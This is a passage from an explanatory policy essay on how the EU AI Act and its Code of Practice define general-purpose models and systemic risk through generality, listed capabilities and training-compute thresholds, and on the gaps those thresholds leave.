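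Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right. Perplexity could help developers decide when to test more widely, but they would still need a list of dangerous capabilities to choose what to test for and which safeguards to add.

### How EU law uses both

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its breadth, meaning its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The strictest duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", a group that includes any model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the Code of Practice gives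 them the list in the table as a starting point.

Each part makes up for a weakness in another. Lawmakers didn't have to foresee every dangerous skill, because the law covers any broad and powerful model, whatever its skills turn out to be. Developers don't have to test for "generality", because the Code names particular risks. The Code also requires them to look for other risks, which a fixed list would not.

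In practice, regulators use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for both generality and high-impact capabilities. European Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

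Training computation is easy to check but may become a worse guide to ability as methods improve. A person from METR whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity for much the same reason. Suppose that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The later model might not qualify by comparison with the most advanced models either, because they would have improved too. It could be just as useful to an attacker as its predecessor but no longer count as high-impact, unless the Commission used its power to designate it.

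The definition also excludes narrow systems from the start. A biology model that could only design viruses would probably not be general-purpose, so these duties would not apply to it, even if it gave an expert more help with a new pathogen than any chatbot could.
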